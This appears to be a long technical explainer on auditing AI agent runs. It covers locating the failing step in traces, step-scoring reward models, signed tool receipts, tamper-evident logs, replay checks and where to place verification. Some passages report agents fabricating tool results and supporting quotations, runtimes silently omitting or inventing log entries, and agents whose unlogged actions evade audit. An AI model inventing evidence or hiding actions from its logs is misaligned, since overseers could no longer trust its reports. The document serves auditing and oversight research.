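Resetting the threshold with examples from the intended use restores the guarantee, but someone has to find those examples. If 3% to 18% of an agent's citations are unsupported, people would have to check roughly 550 to 3,300 citations to find 99 unsupported ones, or 50 to 300 to find the minimum of nine.

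## Finding the step that went wrong

A failed citation check or a wrong final number shows that a run went wrong, but not where. To repair the agent, a developer needs to know which step to change. Errors tend to start early and look harmless by the end, so an auditor usually starts from the answer and works backwards.

### Working backwards through a trace

Here is a longer version of the revenue example, in which the model ends up using the wrong price index. The right answer is still 4%.

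| Step | What the model did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guessed that prices rose about 10% | It never used the guess |
| 2 | Searched for the price rise without naming the year | A page gave 15%, the figure for an earlier year |
| 3 | Looked up the official index to check the 15% | The index rose from 100 to 125, but the model wrote that the figures agreed |
| 4 | Ran a program with a typing mistake | The interpreter returned an error message |
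| 5 | Ran a corrected program that divided 260 by 1.15 | The interpreter returned 226 million and 13% |
| 6 | Answered 13% | |

The auditor can apply four tests:

1. Replay the deterministic steps, meaning those that always give the same result for the same input. The program from step 5 returns 13% again, which rules out an execution error there.
2. Fetch the sources again. The page still says 15%, but for the wrong year. If the page has changed since the run, only a stored copy can settle what the model read.
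3. Test each step against its inputs. Step 6 reports what step 5 returned, and step 5 uses the figure from step 2, so both pass. Step 3 fails, because the model had the 125 in front of it. Hirsch and colleagues trace citation errors between agents with the same kind of test.
4. Replace a suspect step and rerun from there. The auditor changes the 15% to 25% and lets the model continue. If the answer becomes 4%, the wrong figure caused the failure. As when replacing a tool result, the auditor also needs plain reruns for comparison.

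The fourth test needs a working copy of the agent and its tools. The others need only the trace, the tools and the sources, provided the trace is genuine.

### The first, the decisive and the most visible error

The first wrong step is the guess in step 1, but correcting it would change nothing. The most visible wrong step is step 4, the only one with an error message, but the model fixed that mistake itself. The decisive step is the one that caused the run to end with a wrong answer, and researchers disagree about how to define it.

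Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it by an imagined repair. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Then

t* = the smallest t for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

Correcting either step 2 or step 3 would have saved the revenue run, so step 2 is the decisive one under the rule. The definition also lets later steps change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that would make even the harmless guess in step 1 decisive, since a run succeeds if every later step is right. Applying the definition therefore takes some judgment.

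Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later step has the job of catching a mistake, they treat the run as recoverable until that step misses it. The model did step 3 in order to check the 15%, so under this rule step 3 is decisive. (Their formal version requires every possible continuation to fail. A model could in principle repeat its search at any time before answering, so the rule about who was supposed to check does most of the work.)

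Both definitions are useful to a developer, since the first points to the search query and the second to the check. Neither determines who is legally to blame.

### How often automatic methods find the step

Reading long traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find the step that went wrong. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. If one search agent carried out both steps 2 and 3 and the error was in step 2, a method that picked step 3 would be right about the agent but wrong about the step.

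Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failures. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling them and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o was then tested on the traces with several methods. It was best at naming the agent when it read the whole trace at once, with 53.5% accuracy. It was best at naming the step when it went through the trace one step at a time, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. On the shorter runs, reading everything at once found the step less often than a random guess would. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's step-level accuracy was close to zero.

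Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked them for the failing step. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52% of short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of long ones. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs but the right step in only 36%. The long test set appears to contain 28 runs, so the two Claude models' step results differ by only one run.

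Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open-weight models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier found the failing step in 48% of short runs, while the best prompt found it in 14%. They conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the failing step than their outputs do. But the classifiers learned from labeled failures and the prompted models did not, so part of the gap may be because the classifiers learned where failures usually occur.

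An auditor's accuracy also depends on how much it can see. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the prompts and context it received. TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, includes those inputs for 220 failed runs. With full traces, their best method that only reads the trace named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and details of the system's setup, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps.

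When the method knew the right answer to the original task, letting it replay parts of the run raised step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. Without that answer, replay raised accuracy only from 26.1% to 27.6%. The small gain is a little surprising because replay is the most direct test of a cause, but a rerun can only test candidates the method has already proposed.

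Early errors can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists, the method found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of the sequence but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible problem until a later step fails.

### Tracing error signals upstream

Later steps inherit an error and produce failed calls and retries, which look more suspicious than the error itself. Do, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover.

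Their method, SOAP, has an open-weight model read the failed run and gives each step t a base score Sₜ from the model's internal activations. The score is high when the step fits poorly with patterns found in a collection of other failed runs, where most individual steps are still ordinary. SOAP then uses the model's attention, a measure of how much each part of a text draws on earlier parts, to estimate how strongly each step depends on the ones before it. If wᵢₜ is the share of step t's dependence that falls on step i, the final score is

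scoreᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ, where Bᵢ = Σ wᵢₜSₜ / Σ wᵢₜ, summed over all later steps t

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the later suspicion flows back.

Suppose the base scores in a run are 0.6 for a search, 0.3 for a calculation and 0.8 for the answer, so the answer scores highest. The calculation depends entirely on the search, while the answer depends 75% on the search and 25% on the calculation. With γ = 0.6, B for the search is (1 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.8)/1.75 ≈ 0.51, so its final score is about 0.91. The calculation's final score is 0.78, and the answer stays at 0.80 because nothing comes after it. The search now has the highest score, so SOAP picks it.

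The table compares step-level accuracy on the two parts of Who&When. The test runs are not identical across rows, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Short runs (%) | Long runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 |

With SOAP, a small model comes close to much larger ones. Most of this performance comes from the base score, which reached 39.2% and 33.3% on its own. Tracing the signals upstream added 8.5 points on short runs but only about one point on long ones, where contamination can build up the most. SOAP also needs some labeled errors, which Do and colleagues used to choose γ and other settings.

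### When several causes are defensible

All these scores assume that each failure has one right answer. For the MP-Bench benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of a good run. One may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

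When each failure is labeled with only one cause, a reasonable answer can be marked wrong. If 40% of failures had two equally plausible causes, an auditor with perfect judgment would match the label only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time.

MP-Bench scores a ranked list instead. In one version, each step's value is the share of experts who blamed it, divided by log₂(rank + 1). The score is the sum of these values divided by the highest possible sum. Suppose all three experts blame the search in the revenue example and two of them also blame the check. A model that lists the check first and the search second gets 0.67 + 1/log₂3 ≈ 1.30. The highest possible sum is 1.42, so the model scores 0.91. A benchmark that accepted only the search would give the model's first choice zero.

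By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on runs from a hand-built system, where random rankings scored 0.24, and 0.80 on runs from automatically generated systems, where random rankings scored 0.42. Combining models from different companies generally worked better than sampling one model repeatedly.

Both the single-label benchmarks and the models themselves probably lowered the early scores. In and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks alone were responsible, but they didn't score the same predictions with and without the single-label restriction. The models seem to matter too, since the newer ones in Zheng and colleagues' study did far better than GPT-4o on a single-label benchmark.

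How much experts disagree also depends on their instructions. MP-Bench deliberately gave its experts no guidance on which strategy to prefer. The experts who labeled TraceElephant had to choose one step under a shared rule, and their agreement was 0.64 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). A developer who wants consistent answers should first decide whether to blame the step that introduced an error or the one that should have caught it.

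### Models that score each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. Developers use the step scores to choose among several attempts at a question or to reward good steps during training.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, trained such a model on about 86,000 steps from scientific problems, some of which used web search or Python. A step that uses a tool raises three extra questions: whether the model chose the right tool, whether the arguments were correct, and whether it interpreted the result properly. To label the training steps, the researchers first ran the tools and marked crashes, timeouts and empty searches as wrong. They then had a model continue from each remaining step K times and calculated

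success rate = continuations that reach the right answer / K

A step counted as correct if its success rate was high enough, and a language model also judged the use of tools. Steps in plain language had no tool to run, so their labels came only from the second stage. Under this rule, a wrong step can pass if the model usually recovers from it. Agents often recover, as most did in the Wikipedia runs with one falsified result.

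Sci-PRM improved results in both uses. When it chose among several answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on a chemistry benchmark rose from 60.1% to 66.2%, compared with 64.7% for a majority vote. When it was used as a training signal, the same model scored 54.6% on a test about molecules and proteins, compared with 40.2% for training on final answers alone. On the two other tests, it beat final-answer training by only 0.9 and 3.7 points.

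Sci-PRM remains weak at judging tool steps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted steps that are correct with the share of correct steps that are accepted, was 0.56 on tool steps and 0.83 on the others. Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, also scored 0.56 on tool steps. Random guessing has nearly the same gap (0.35 and 0.61), so much of the difference probably arises because a smaller share of the tool steps in the test were correct. Sci-PRM also rejected 88% of the invented papers in search results, but it rejected 46% of the real ones too.

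Its main advantage is speed, because it judges a call without running the tool. On one set of tool steps, it took 0.76 seconds per step and was right 76% of the time, while a judge that could run the tools took 283 seconds per step and was right 86% of the time.

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, use fixed rules in place of a trained judge. The rules extract specific items from a run and check them:

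- whether a quoted passage appears in the source
- whether an arithmetic equality holds
- whether replaying a program's tests gives the recorded result
- whether cropping an image again gives the same crop

Language that contains no such item gets no score, so changing the surrounding explanation has no effect.

The step scores help most when the final answers give the model nothing to learn from. Training compares several attempts at the same question, and if all of them fail, their outcome rewards are identical. The verifier can still favor an attempt that quoted its source accurately. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several articles, training on final answers alone gave 57.7% accuracy. Adding scores from a language model gave 58.3%, and adding the rules gave 60.2%. On visual mathematics, the rules did slightly worse than the language model (34.5% against 35.2%),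 perhaps because they don't check whether the model understood the image.

A pass shows only that the item has the property the rule tests. In the revenue run, the 15% does appear on the page and 260/1.15 is about 226, so such rules would pass both steps that lead to the wrong answer. In another test on HotpotQA, training on step scores alone barely improved the model (from 46.8% to 47.3%), even though the scores came from comparing the evidence with the correct passages.

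### Right answers from defective runs

A defective run can go unnoticed when its answer is right, because nobody starts a failure audit. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found such a run at the chipmaker Infineon while testing agents that extract values from datasheets, the documents that list a component's specifications. A Qwen model gave correct values for every item without opening the datasheet, and it invented supporting quotations. A setting meant to guarantee a well-formed answer had forced the output into the answer format from the first token, so the model could not call a tool. Checking the values against the datasheet did not reveal the problem, but the log of tool calls did, because it was empty.

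Ye and Lin then wrote two rules for runs with correct values. One flags a run that made no call to navigate the document. The other flags a run that navigated but used neither the text search nor the table extractor, which the agent could have used for a second look. The rules caught all 50 faults the researchers planted and flagged none of 207 normal runs.

The score of 50 out of 50 follows from the design, because each planted fault withheld exactly the tools that a rule looks for. The absence of false alarms is more informative, but the 207 runs cover only 25 different items. If each item counts as one independent case, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate p is about 11%, from (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05.

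An agent can also use all its tools and still read the wrong document. To test this, Ye and Lin made the tools return either nothing or the contents of a different datasheet. The agents answered in only 8 of 100 such runs. All 8 answers were wrong, and 6 of them accurately reported what was in the wrong datasheet. The two rules can't catch such runs, because the agents made the expected calls. Searching the intended datasheet for the quoted text exposed all 11 quotations that agents recorded from the wrong one. No one has measured how often the rules would catch faults outside their definitions.

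When a run fails, a separate set of rules assigns each error to a tool or to the model's reasoning. Wrong content from a tool is a tool error, while choosing the wrong tool, dropping a condition such as the operating temperature, or skipping a check is a reasoning error. In 27 runs that a person had labeled independently, these rules found only 3 of the 6 problematic ones.

Infineon's live service has handled 126 jobs. The logging covers 17 of them, and 14 of those could have triggered a flag, but none did. A person found the run that prompted the study by reading the trace.

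## Records that show what a tool returned

An audit that starts from a trace is only as reliable as the trace. A model's own account of its tool use is weak evidence because models sometimes invent tool results, as Gurram found. The runtime is a better source because it executes the calls and receives the results.

But runtimes also omit events from their records. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the runtime rejected the reply, prompted it for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked calls that the model had made, and nothing in them showed a gap. Dai and colleagues also audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime.

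### What a receipt contains

Hashes and digital signatures are standard ways to make a record harder to fake. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Someone who kept the hash of a web page can therefore confirm later that a stored copy is unchanged. A signature is made from the data and a secret key. Only a holder of the key can produce a valid signature, and any change to the data makes the signature invalid.

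Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, combines the two in a system called NabaOS. The runtime writes a receipt for every tool call, using a key that the model never receives. This is the receipt for a search of a user's email:

| Field | Content in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A unique code | Links a claim to one call |
| Tool name | email_search | Identifies the tool that ran |
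| Input hash | Hash of the search terms | Confirms a stored copy of the request |
| Output hash | Hash of the raw result | Confirms a stored copy of the result |
| Result count | 3 | Exposes wrong counts and false claims that nothing turned up |
| Facts | Sender Alice, subject "Deadline update" | Exposes wrong names, dates and prices |
| Time and duration | When the call ran, and 150 milliseconds | Places the call in the run |
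| Signature | Computed with the secret key | Exposes changes to the signed fields |

Suppose the model tells the user, "Alice sent you five emails," and attaches the receipt's ID. The checking software looks up the ID, confirms the signature and finds that the receipt records only three emails, so the claim fails. If no receipt had that ID, the model would have invented the call. The software labels a sentence such as "Alice seems worried about the deadline" as an inference, because it can confirm that emails from Alice exist but not that she is worried.

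The formula for the signature has a gap:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(ID, tool name, input hash, output hash, time; secret key)

HMAC computes a signature from a hash function and a secret key. Basu writes that the signature also protects the result count, but the formula omits the count and the facts. Someone who could edit stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. Anyone with the raw output could detect the change by recounting the results, though signing every field would be simpler.

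### How many errors receipts catch

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages, including 1,200 with a planted error. NabaOS caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It did worse on inferences presented as facts (82.3%), partly because it relies on the model to label its own inferences. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and took less than 15 milliseconds per response. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six equally common types of error average 87%.

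The planted errors were simple. To create a wrong count, Basu changed "3 emails" to "5 emails" in a correct response. Errors should also be much rarer in ordinary use than in this test, where two responses in three contained one. If 5% of responses contained an error, the same rates would produce warnings for about 44 wrong responses and 38 correct ones in every 1,000, so nearly half the warnings would be false.

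A valid receipt can also record a false result. If a search returns the page with the wrong price rise of 15%, or a faulty calculator returns 0%, the runtime signs that result like any other. Of the responses that NabaOS marked as fully verified, 1.3% were wrong, mostly because the tool's own output was wrong.

### Who can check the signature

HMAC uses the same key to sign receipts and to check them. That works when users run the agent themselves and only want to catch the model's mistakes. If a company runs the agent and a client disputes what it did, the client can't check the receipts without the key, and anyone who has the key could forge them, including the company.

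Public-key signatures remove part of this problem, because a private key signs each receipt and a separate public key checks it. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the private key in a separate program between the agent and its tools. Each receipt records whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded, so a rejected call doesn't look like a success. In 60 live runs, software that compared the model's replies with the receipts caught 25 of 26 replies with unsupported claims, but it also flagged 13 of 34 sound ones. All 40 receipts in a separate fault test passed verification, so the main difficulty was probably matching ordinary sentences to receipts. The design also requires that the agent have no other route to its tools, such as a command line.

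The company still holds the private key, though, so a dishonest company could still sign false receipts. Three other kinds of record give an outsider more to go on:

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt signed by the service that the agent called | The service vouches that it received this call and returned this result | Whether the result is true and whether the agent made other calls |
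| Log whose latest hash a second party holds | Nobody has since changed, removed or reordered the earlier entries | Whether the entries were true and complete when written |
| Proof of computation | A particular program produced this output from these inputs | Whether it was the right program and whether the inputs were true |

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes the first kind. A service such as a mail provider signs a record of the call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The company running the agent doesn't have the service's key, so it can't forge a record even if it controls the whole runtime. It could still persuade the service to sign a false one. And if the calculator runs on the company's own machine, there is no outside service to sign the record.

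Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, because services have no reason yet to issue such receipts.

Publishers can also sign the tools themselves, but *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correctly signed tool can do its advertised job while hidden code leaks the user's data.

### Logs that reveal later changes

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 5, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 6. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated actions. The chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those to the last entry, because no later entry held its hash.

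They fixed this by sealing every 100 entries with a Merkle tree. The recorder hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. A Merkle tree also allows a short proof that an entry belongs to the log. With eight entries, someone who has one entry and three other hashes can recompute the root. *Right to History (2026)* cites a design that needs only a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events.

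These tests didn't change the later hashes, but someone who controls the log can recompute them. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, an administrator can rewrite a chain from any point, or cut off its end, and still have a valid chain. Detecting this requires a copy of the latest hash that the administrator can't change. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish each Merkle root on a public blockchain. When they created ten internally consistent alternative versions of the log, comparison with the published roots exposed all ten, none of which the chain or the Merkle tree had detected.

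A timestamping service or a shared public log can also hold the roots, often more cheaply, if the parties agree in advance to trust it. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a company's internal audits need only a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

None of this helps if someone takes over the recorder and writes false entries from then on. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets out what a record of an agent's actions should guarantee: that an action took place, what its inputs and outputs were, and where it came in the sequence. The guarantee for inputs and outputs covers what the system logged at the time, not whether running the agent again would give the same output.

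### Actions that never reach the log

Dai and colleagues tested whether verifying that a record is unchanged also shows that it is true. They added a hash chain to the records of aider, another coding agent, and made its runtime write false records. The runtime left out a model reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

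Checking a record against a second, separate record worked much better than reading it carefully. The best of three model readers noticed 49% of changes in a larger set of altered records and also called 5% of clean records altered. Dai and colleagues kept a separate log of the messages passing between runtime and model and of the processes that the agent started. They counted an item missing from the runtime's record as an omission and an item found only in that record as a fabrication. On a fresh set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

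The second log is independent of the runtime, but one company could control both, so copies held by an outsider are stronger evidence. In the same runs, the model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the second log exactly.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email with an attachment. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four. The signed log can therefore no longer support the firm's claim, although the fourth email doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

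Zhao proves that an agent's own records can never confirm a claim such as "every email the agent sent was approved." A log in which every email has an approval could come from an agent that logged every email, or from one that also sent an unapproved email and left it out. The log is the same in both cases, so no check that uses only the log can distinguish them. One email without a recorded approval disproves the claim if the record of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim requires evidence that would reveal any unapproved email.

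Approvals also need an independent record. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server that issues permissions had no approval covering the email. Even a signed approval shows only that someone with the right key signed it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents (2026)* calls it an open problem to prove that a person understood and intended the specific result.

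Receipts from outside services can be incomplete too. If a public log holds 20 receipts but returns only ten, each of those ten still passes every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log or having services publish receipts to several independent logs. If the agent acts without calling any participating service, no receipt exists.

### Proofs that a computation was run

An auditor can check the output of a short deterministic program by running it again. A proof of computation is more useful when the program takes a long time or its inputs are secret.

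A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, runs a program and proves that it did so correctly without revealing private inputs. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs (2026)* describes how the machine expands the program into tables that contain the full history of the run. If these tables satisfy a set of algebraic equations representing the rules of execution, the machine can generate a proof for others to check. A false run can also satisfy the equations if they are too loose.

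A proof would not have fixed the Burnside program described earlier, because Python had already run it correctly.

Proving that a particular language model produced a text is much slower, taking about 120 seconds per interaction according to Zhou (2026) in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*. One of the two main alternatives Zhou discusses is hardware attestation, in which a protected part of a processor certifies which code it is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)* points out that an outsider learns little from this if the code is secret.

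The other alternative is replay, in which an auditor runs the declared model on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. Suppose a company has secretly substituted a different model, whose output fails the comparison on a share p of prompts. The chance that it passes n independent checks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 50, this falls to 1% when p is about 0.09. After 50 passes, the auditor can therefore be 99% confident that the two models differ noticeably on no more than about 9% of similar prompts. A model that misbehaves on only one rare prompt would almost certainly pass.

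Replay also needs a model that gives nearly the same output each time. In Zhou's tests, the score for matching characters between runs was 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Zhou sets the passing score for prose at 0.10, but outputs from different providers' models averaged 0.114, which the paper wrongly describes as below that threshold. A substitute model could often pass on this score alone, although Zhou also uses three other similarity measures.

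### Why one verified agent is not enough

Suppose one agent searches for figures, a second calculates with them and a third writes the report, and an auditor can replay only the first and third. Replaying the third shows that it correctly processed the message it received from the second, but the second may have used a different model or altered the figures. A signature on that message would identify the second agent as the sender but wouldn't show how it produced the message.

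Zhou generalizes this as the Chain Verifiability Theorem. If one agent in a chain is unverifiable, no later output can be traced with certainty back to the start through a legitimate computation, even if every later agent is fully verifiable. Human review or a second run of the unverifiable step can restore traceability.

The theorem concerns how the agents reached a result, so it doesn't prevent someone from checking the result directly. Lean can check a proof no matter which agents wrote it. Anyone with the revenue figures and the price rise can recompute the 208 million without knowing anything about the second agent.

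### Influence and support

A provenance graph records how the parts of a run are connected. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a graph whose nodes include documents, tool results, claims and actions. Labeled links show how the nodes relate.

The survey separates what influenced an answer from what supports it. Suppose a search for the official inflation figure times out, so the model uses a news page that gives 25%. The timeout influenced the answer because it led the model to the news page, but only the news page supports the answer as well as having influenced it. A source can also support a claim without having influenced it, for example when a model writes the claim from memory and then finds a citation for it.

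A runtime can record which calls ran and which results the model received. Judging whether a source supports a claim is a further step, and it is as uncertain as the citation checks described earlier.

Few of the 71 works in the survey report traces protected against later changes. No benchmark it catalogs tests all the connections from source to answer. Wang and colleagues found the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some protected systems, but the audit of 16 frameworks in *Hearsay* also suggests that few systems have this protection.

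The links also need protection, because someone could attach a genuine citation from one run to a claim from another, and the citation and the log would still pass separate checks. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) guard against this by computing one hash over the exact words of the claim, the source passage, the version of the source and the sequence of steps. Their verifier caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempted swaps. Checking the citation and the log separately caught only 18% of the swaps that moved a claim, and giving both the same run number raised this to 23%.

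These receipts still rely on the runtime to record events accurately, and they don't show that a tool's output supports the claim based on it. Hu and colleagues designed 16 claims to fool a simple test that looked for shared words, and the test accepted all of them even though every receipt was valid.

### Privacy and storage

A log detailed enough for an audit may contain private messages, customer records and trade secrets. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the main log, and encrypt the rest under a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can then receive the keys to only those three. But if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, every event in that batch becomes readable.

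A hash alone can reveal the original value when that value is easy to guess. If a log contains the hash of a whole-number percentage, anyone can hash every value from 0 to 100 and find the match. Figuera's public receipts have encrypted contents, but they still reveal which service signed each one.

Destroying the keys makes the private content unreadable while leaving the chain of hashes intact. But if no other copy exists, nobody can check what the tool returned. The same happens if the owner of Figuera's receipts loses the decryption key.

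The protection itself takes little time or storage. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, recording each event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log, so 100,000 events fill about 51 megabytes. Publishing a root for every 100 of those events would cost an estimated $2.30 in total on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Each of Figuera's receipts is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create. Keeping copies of the hashed web pages and files can take far more space.

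## Where to place the checks

Even with a reliable log of a run, a designer still has to decide which parts to check before anyone uses the answer. The designer can check every step, only the result, or some combination of the two. Step checks and final checks miss different errors, and every check takes extra work.

### Checking only the result

The classic argument for checking the result comes from a computer networking paper, *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984). Its example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A faulty disk, a bug in the copying software, a memory error or the network could damage the file, so a perfect network would remove only one of these threats. B therefore reads the finished copy back from its own disk, computes a checksum (a short number calculated from the contents) and sends it to A. The transfer is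 complete if this matches the checksum of the original; otherwise the program starts again.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe a network at M.I.T. that checked every link and still corrupted files. Checksums protected the data between gateways, the computers that joined the local networks, but not while it sat in a gateway's memory. Programmers had assumed that the network was reliable. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and the owners of some damaged operating system files had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

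A final check is enough only if it covers the whole requirement. In a file transfer it can, because the copy has to equal the original and A still has the original. In the revenue example, someone might check the 208 million by multiplying it by 1.25, which gives the later revenue figure of 260 million. That confirms the division but not the price index. If the search had returned the wrong price rise of 15%, the model would have reported about 226 million, and 226 × 1.15 is also about 260. The check passes with any index because it reuses the index it would need to test. Checking the whole requirement would mean returning to the manager's question and finding the price rise independently.

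Retrying must also have a fair chance of working. Network faults are mostly random, but a model that misreads a task may fail on every attempt, as GPT-5 did on some of the coding tasks described earlier. And the check must come before any irreversible action. Computer A can discard a bad copy and send another, but an agent that has sent a payment may not get the money back.

Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline because it depends on where the ends are. In a phone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence, so the network can let small errors through. Someone playing back a recorded message can't ask, so errors along the way matter more. Similarly, a manager who knows the business may question a growth rate of 30%, but a program that copies the figure into a budget won't check whether it is plausible.

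### Answers that come with a certificate

Some programs make the final check easy by returning evidence with the answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that take an input x and return an answer y and a certificate w. A separate and usually much simpler program, the checker, accepts y only if w proves it correct for x.

Suppose the task is to find the largest number that divides both 84 and 30. The program returns 6, along with the equation

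6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84

The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 30 and 84 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the answer.

A certificate can also prove that a problem has no solution, even though there is no proposed answer to test. Suppose a manager wants to divide the staff into two teams, but some pairs of people refuse to work together. If a valid division exists, the two teams are the certificate. If none exists, the program can return a ring with an odd number of people in which each person refuses to work with the next. Neighbors in the ring would have to be on different teams, so the teams would have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number of people.

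A bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms, convinced two of the paper's authors that programs should work this way. In 1993, a researcher sent them a graph that LEDA had classified as impossible to draw without crossing lines, and a drawing of it with no crossings. The algorithm had been proved correct, but its implementation contained a mistake. The two authors changed the program so that whenever it gave a negative answer, it also returned a part of the graph that can't be drawn without crossings.

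The certificate covers only the input the program received. If a model leaves out one of the refusals when it calls the tool, the checker will accept a valid certificate for the wrong staffing problem. Running the checker on the manager's original list would catch this. But no calculation can certify a retrieved fact such as the 25% price rise, because whether that fact is true depends on what happened to prices.

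Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Autonomous Research Agents* that the clearest audited successes in AI-driven research pair a model that proposes results with a program that tests them. One example is AlphaTensor, which accepted only algebraically valid methods of multiplying matrices. Such checks are rare in the systems they surveyed. Of the nine that ran the whole research cycle on their own, only one had an external check built into the cycle, and that system predates language-model agents.

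### Checking every step

Checking each step can save a lot of work, even when the final check is perfect. Suppose each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and a perfect final check sends every failed run back to the start. A 20-step run succeeds 36% of the time, so the agent needs an average of 2.8 attempts, or about 56 steps. With a perfect check after every step, it repeats only the steps that fail and needs about 21. For a 100-step task, the averages are about 16,900 steps with only the final check and 105 with step checks. Saltzer and colleagues make the same point about sending long files over an unreliable network. They add that the lower-level checks don't have to be perfect, since the final check will catch what they miss.

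*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent in which ordinary software decides whether each step may proceed, and the model can't overrule it. Most checks are gates, which are fixed rules written in code. A gate might require that a result is not empty, has the expected type and contains no error message. A judge is a language model that answers a question no gate can settle, such as whether the evidence supports the answer. When a step fails too often, the agent stops and reports which check the step failed.

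One test of part of the design used a small model with 8 billion parameters and five questions that each require four linked facts. Without checks, the agent kept calling tools until it reached a limit and never gave an answer. With gates, it answered correctly in 8 of 10 runs and declined to answer in the other two. The second five runs repeated the first five exactly, so the result amounts to four correct answers out of five questions.

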